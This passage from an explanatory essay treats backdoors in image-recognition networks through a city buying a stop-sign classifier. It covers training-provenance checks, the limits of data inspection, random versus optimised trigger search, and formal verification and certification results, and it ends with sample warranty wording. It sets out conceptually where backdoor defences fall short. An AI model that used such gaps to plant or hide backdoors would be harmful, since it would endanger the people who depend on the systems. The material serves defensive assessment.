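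In one experiment, half of the providers each inserted a different backdoor, and the method identified 99.6% of them. It worked with as few as three providers. The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones don't cooperate or use identical backdoors. Because the client chooses the starting weights, a provider can't search for a set that suits it.

This is good evidence that a provider followed instructions, but it doesn't show that the instructions were safe. If the client's own photographs include stop signs with yellow squares labelled "speed limit", every honest provider will train the same backdoor into the network and their results will agree. The method also has to run during training, so it can't help a city that has already bought a finished network. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would remove the need to trust any provider, but Jia and colleagues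 think they currently require too much computation to be practical.

The city could also inspect the data, but Pichler and colleagues prove that no inspection method works in every situation, even if the detector has the entire training set and knows exactly what clean data looks like. Suppose the detector's error rate must stay below 5% for every possible kind of clean data and every poison that overlaps with it by at most 1%. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, their formula then requires more than $10^{943}$ training examples. This is a worst case that includes attacks people may never try, and they stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios. A report of "we inspected the data and found no poison" should therefore state what kinds of poison the inspectors were looking for.

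Modern supply chains make complete records hard to get. Reese and colleagues call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and third-party models it builds on. Many sellers could honestly warrant only that they planted no backdoor and know of nobody who did.

### Illustration 3: trying patches at random

For a claim about behaviour, the obvious test is to try many triggers. A colour patch of 22 by 22 pixels contains $22 \times 22 \times 3 = 1{,}452$ numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are

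$$256^{1452} \approx 10^{3497}$$

different patches, before counting the places where an attacker could put them.

Suppose the engineers try 3,000 random patches at one position, and none of them works. If more than 0.1% of all patches worked, there would be less than about a 5% chance of 3,000 failures in a row, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of patches work. But an attacker needs only one working patch, and 0.1% of the $10^{3497}$ possible patches is $10^{3494}$.

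Trying a million patches instead would reduce the bound to about 0.0003%, which still allows more than $10^{3491}$ working patches. Random trials are a poor guide because attackers don't choose patches at random. An optimiser uses the network's scores to search for a patch that works, and it found one for VGG16. A failed search by a good optimiser is much better evidence than 3,000 random failures, although it doesn't give a simple percentage.

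### Proofs that no trigger of a given kind works

Formal verification can cover every patch of a given shape at once. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, start from a trigger shape, a target label and a success rate $\theta$, and try to establish that no trigger of that shape reaches $\theta$. Their triggers are blocks of pixels that replace the same part of every image.

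The method works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ random test images.
2. For each possible position of the patch, let the pixels under it take any value from black to white, and calculate limits on the network's outputs for each image. The limits may be too wide, but they never leave out an output that could occur.
3. If these limits show that no single patch can send all $K$ images to the target label, count the batch as safe.
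4. Repeat with new batches until there is enough evidence either way.

The last step relies on a simple calculation. A trigger that works on a share $\theta$ of images will work on all $K$ random images with probability $\theta^K$. If such a trigger exists, the share of batches that the method can prove safe is therefore at most

$$1 - \theta^K$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, that is 41%. For one small network and the target label "0", the procedure stopped after 95 batches, the fewest its stopping rule allows with the settings used, so every batch must have been safe. If a 90% trigger existed, six safe batches in a row would have less than a 1% chance, so 95 are far stronger evidence than Pham and Sun's 1% error rate requires.

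They tested networks that read handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. There are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ such patches, and each can go in 676 positions. In the main test, they examined six small networks with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each. At the best settings, they verified three networks for all ten target labels and a fourth for nine. Checking one of the larger networks took nearly six hours with ten processes running in parallel.

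Lowering the required success rate to 80% revealed working triggers for two labels in a network trained on clean data. "No backdoor" is true of that network if a backdoor must be planted, but false if any trigger that works on 80% of images counts.

Pham and Sun ran a broader test on 51 networks, some with 1,024 neurons per layer and some convolutional (the type common in image recognition). For 455 of 510 combinations of network and label, they proved that no patch works on every image in a set of up to 100. This doesn't rule out a patch that works on 99 out of 100.

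Pham and Sun also poisoned 45 networks with a white square. The poisoning failed in 12 of them, either because the square worked on too few images or because the network gave every image the target label. These 12 are real examples of case D, and they left them out of the search. The search recovered the exact square in all of the other 33.

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many images a network is certain to label correctly when an attacker adds the same faint pattern to all of them. The pattern covers the whole image, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. Earlier methods let the attacker choose a different pattern for each image, which makes the attacker unrealistically strong and the guarantee weaker. For one small digit-recognition network, assuming a shared pattern raised the share of images guaranteed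 to be labeled correctly from 52% to 63%.

Their results get worse quickly with larger changes and larger networks. Each figure is an average over three runs with 100 images.

| Network | Largest change per pixel, on a scale of 255 | Images certain to be labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Small, digits | 4 | 95.0% |
| Small, digits | 8 | 63.3% |
| Large, digits | 4 | 45.3% |
| Large, digits | 8 | 0% |
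| Smaller ResNet, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3 | 33.0% |
| Larger ResNet, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3 | 0% |

The 63.3% means no single pattern within the limit can make the small network mislabel more than about 37% of those images, which rules out any faint trigger that reaches 80%. The 0% doesn't mean a trigger exists. For one ordinarily trained network, Zeng and colleagues could guarantee only 0.33% of images, yet the strongest of three attacks lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When they trained a network to make such guarantees easier, the guaranteed share rose to about 96%. A seller who wants to offer a proof should therefore plan for it before training. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) develops training methods for this purpose.

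Zeng and colleagues also extend the guarantee from a sample to all images of the same kind. From 1,000 sample images, they conclude with 90% confidence that one digit-recognition network correctly labels more than 84.73% of such images under any shared pattern that changes each pixel by at most 6 out of 255. This limit excludes ordinary stickers, since a black-and-white patch can change a pixel by the full 255. For such a trigger, their certificates look the same for poisoned and clean networks.

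*CBD* (2023) offers a guarantee about detection instead. Its detector is certain to raise an alarm if the attack falls within a "certified region", which depends on how robust the trigger is and how much it changes the image. If there is no alarm, the buyer can rule out attacks inside that region, but still has to judge whether a real attack would fall inside it.

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes the question of whether a trigger exists as

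$$\exists\, \tau \in G^I \;\; \forall x \in A: \quad \arg\max_{j'} N\big(x[I \mapsto \tau]\big)_{j'} = j$$

The question is whether some patch $\tau$, made from a finite set $G$ of pixel values and placed over the pixels $I$, makes the network $N$ give every image $x$ in the set $A$ the label $j$. Checking one given patch against every image is about as hard as ordinary robustness certification, which is already hard in the worst case. Finding out whether any such patch exists is a level harder. Unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can always answer the question with a manageable number of calls to a robustness checker. Proving that a network is equivalent to a given reference is a level easier than proving that it has no trigger, but the buyer usually has no reference.

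This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to verify, as some of Pham and Sun's were. Wurm also suggests why trigger inversion can make clean networks look backdoored. The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, so it may settle on values that no real image can contain. In Wurm's example, the only legal values are 0 and 1, and the "trigger" works only at one half. Real pixels have 256 levels, so the effect is probably smaller for them. The engineers can check for it by rounding the patch to legal values and testing it again. If the patch still works, illegal pixel values don't explain why.

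### Wording for a bounded claim

The seller could put the parts that evidence can support into the warranty:

> This warranty covers the network file with checksum H. For each wrong label, no block of up to 3 by 3 pixels, whatever its colours, makes the network give that label to 90% or more of the stop signs in test collection D when the block is in the same position in every image. We established this by method M, which gives a false assurance for at most 1% of labels. We trained the network on the data and with the code in Annex A, using starting weights and random numbers that the buyer supplied. An independent company repeated the training steps in Annex B and obtained matching results. We make no claim about other triggers, about photographs unlike those in D, or about what other people know about this network.

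The contract needs both the paragraph on triggers, which is a claim about the network's behaviour, and the paragraph on training, which is a claim about its history. If the yellow square in case A covers more than 3 by 3 pixels, the claim about behaviour could be true even of the poisoned network, and the poisoning could be found only in the training records.

The warranty's wording doesn't cover larger patches, photo filters, snow or a patch that works on 85% of stop signs. It also excludes many real stickers, because the proof keeps the patch fixed, while a sticker on a road sign appears in a different place and at a different size in each photograph. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this kind of certification is ineffective against physical objects and against triggers that depend on what the picture shows. The checksum identifies the file that the seller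 verified, so the warranty also doesn't cover tampering when that file is compiled for the car's processor.

The city could reasonably object that this no longer answers its question, which was whether somebody could make its cars ignore stop signs. The seller's statement covers only a nine-pixel patch. That size reflects what current proofs can handle and has little to do with what an attacker would stick on a sign. A purchasing officer may also shorten the warranty to "verified, no backdoor", which would be worse than having no warranty.

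The objection is largely right, but a broader statement would only hide the problem, because the seller couldn't support it. It would help to start by listing the triggers that worry the city, such as Post-it notes, printed patches and bad weather. For each one, the seller would then state whether it has a proof, a search that found nothing, or neither. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's origin with filters and monitoring while it is in use, and the list would show where the city needs those most. For a Post-it note on a full-sized traffic-sign network, the entry would have to be "searched, found none", because none of these proofs covers that case.
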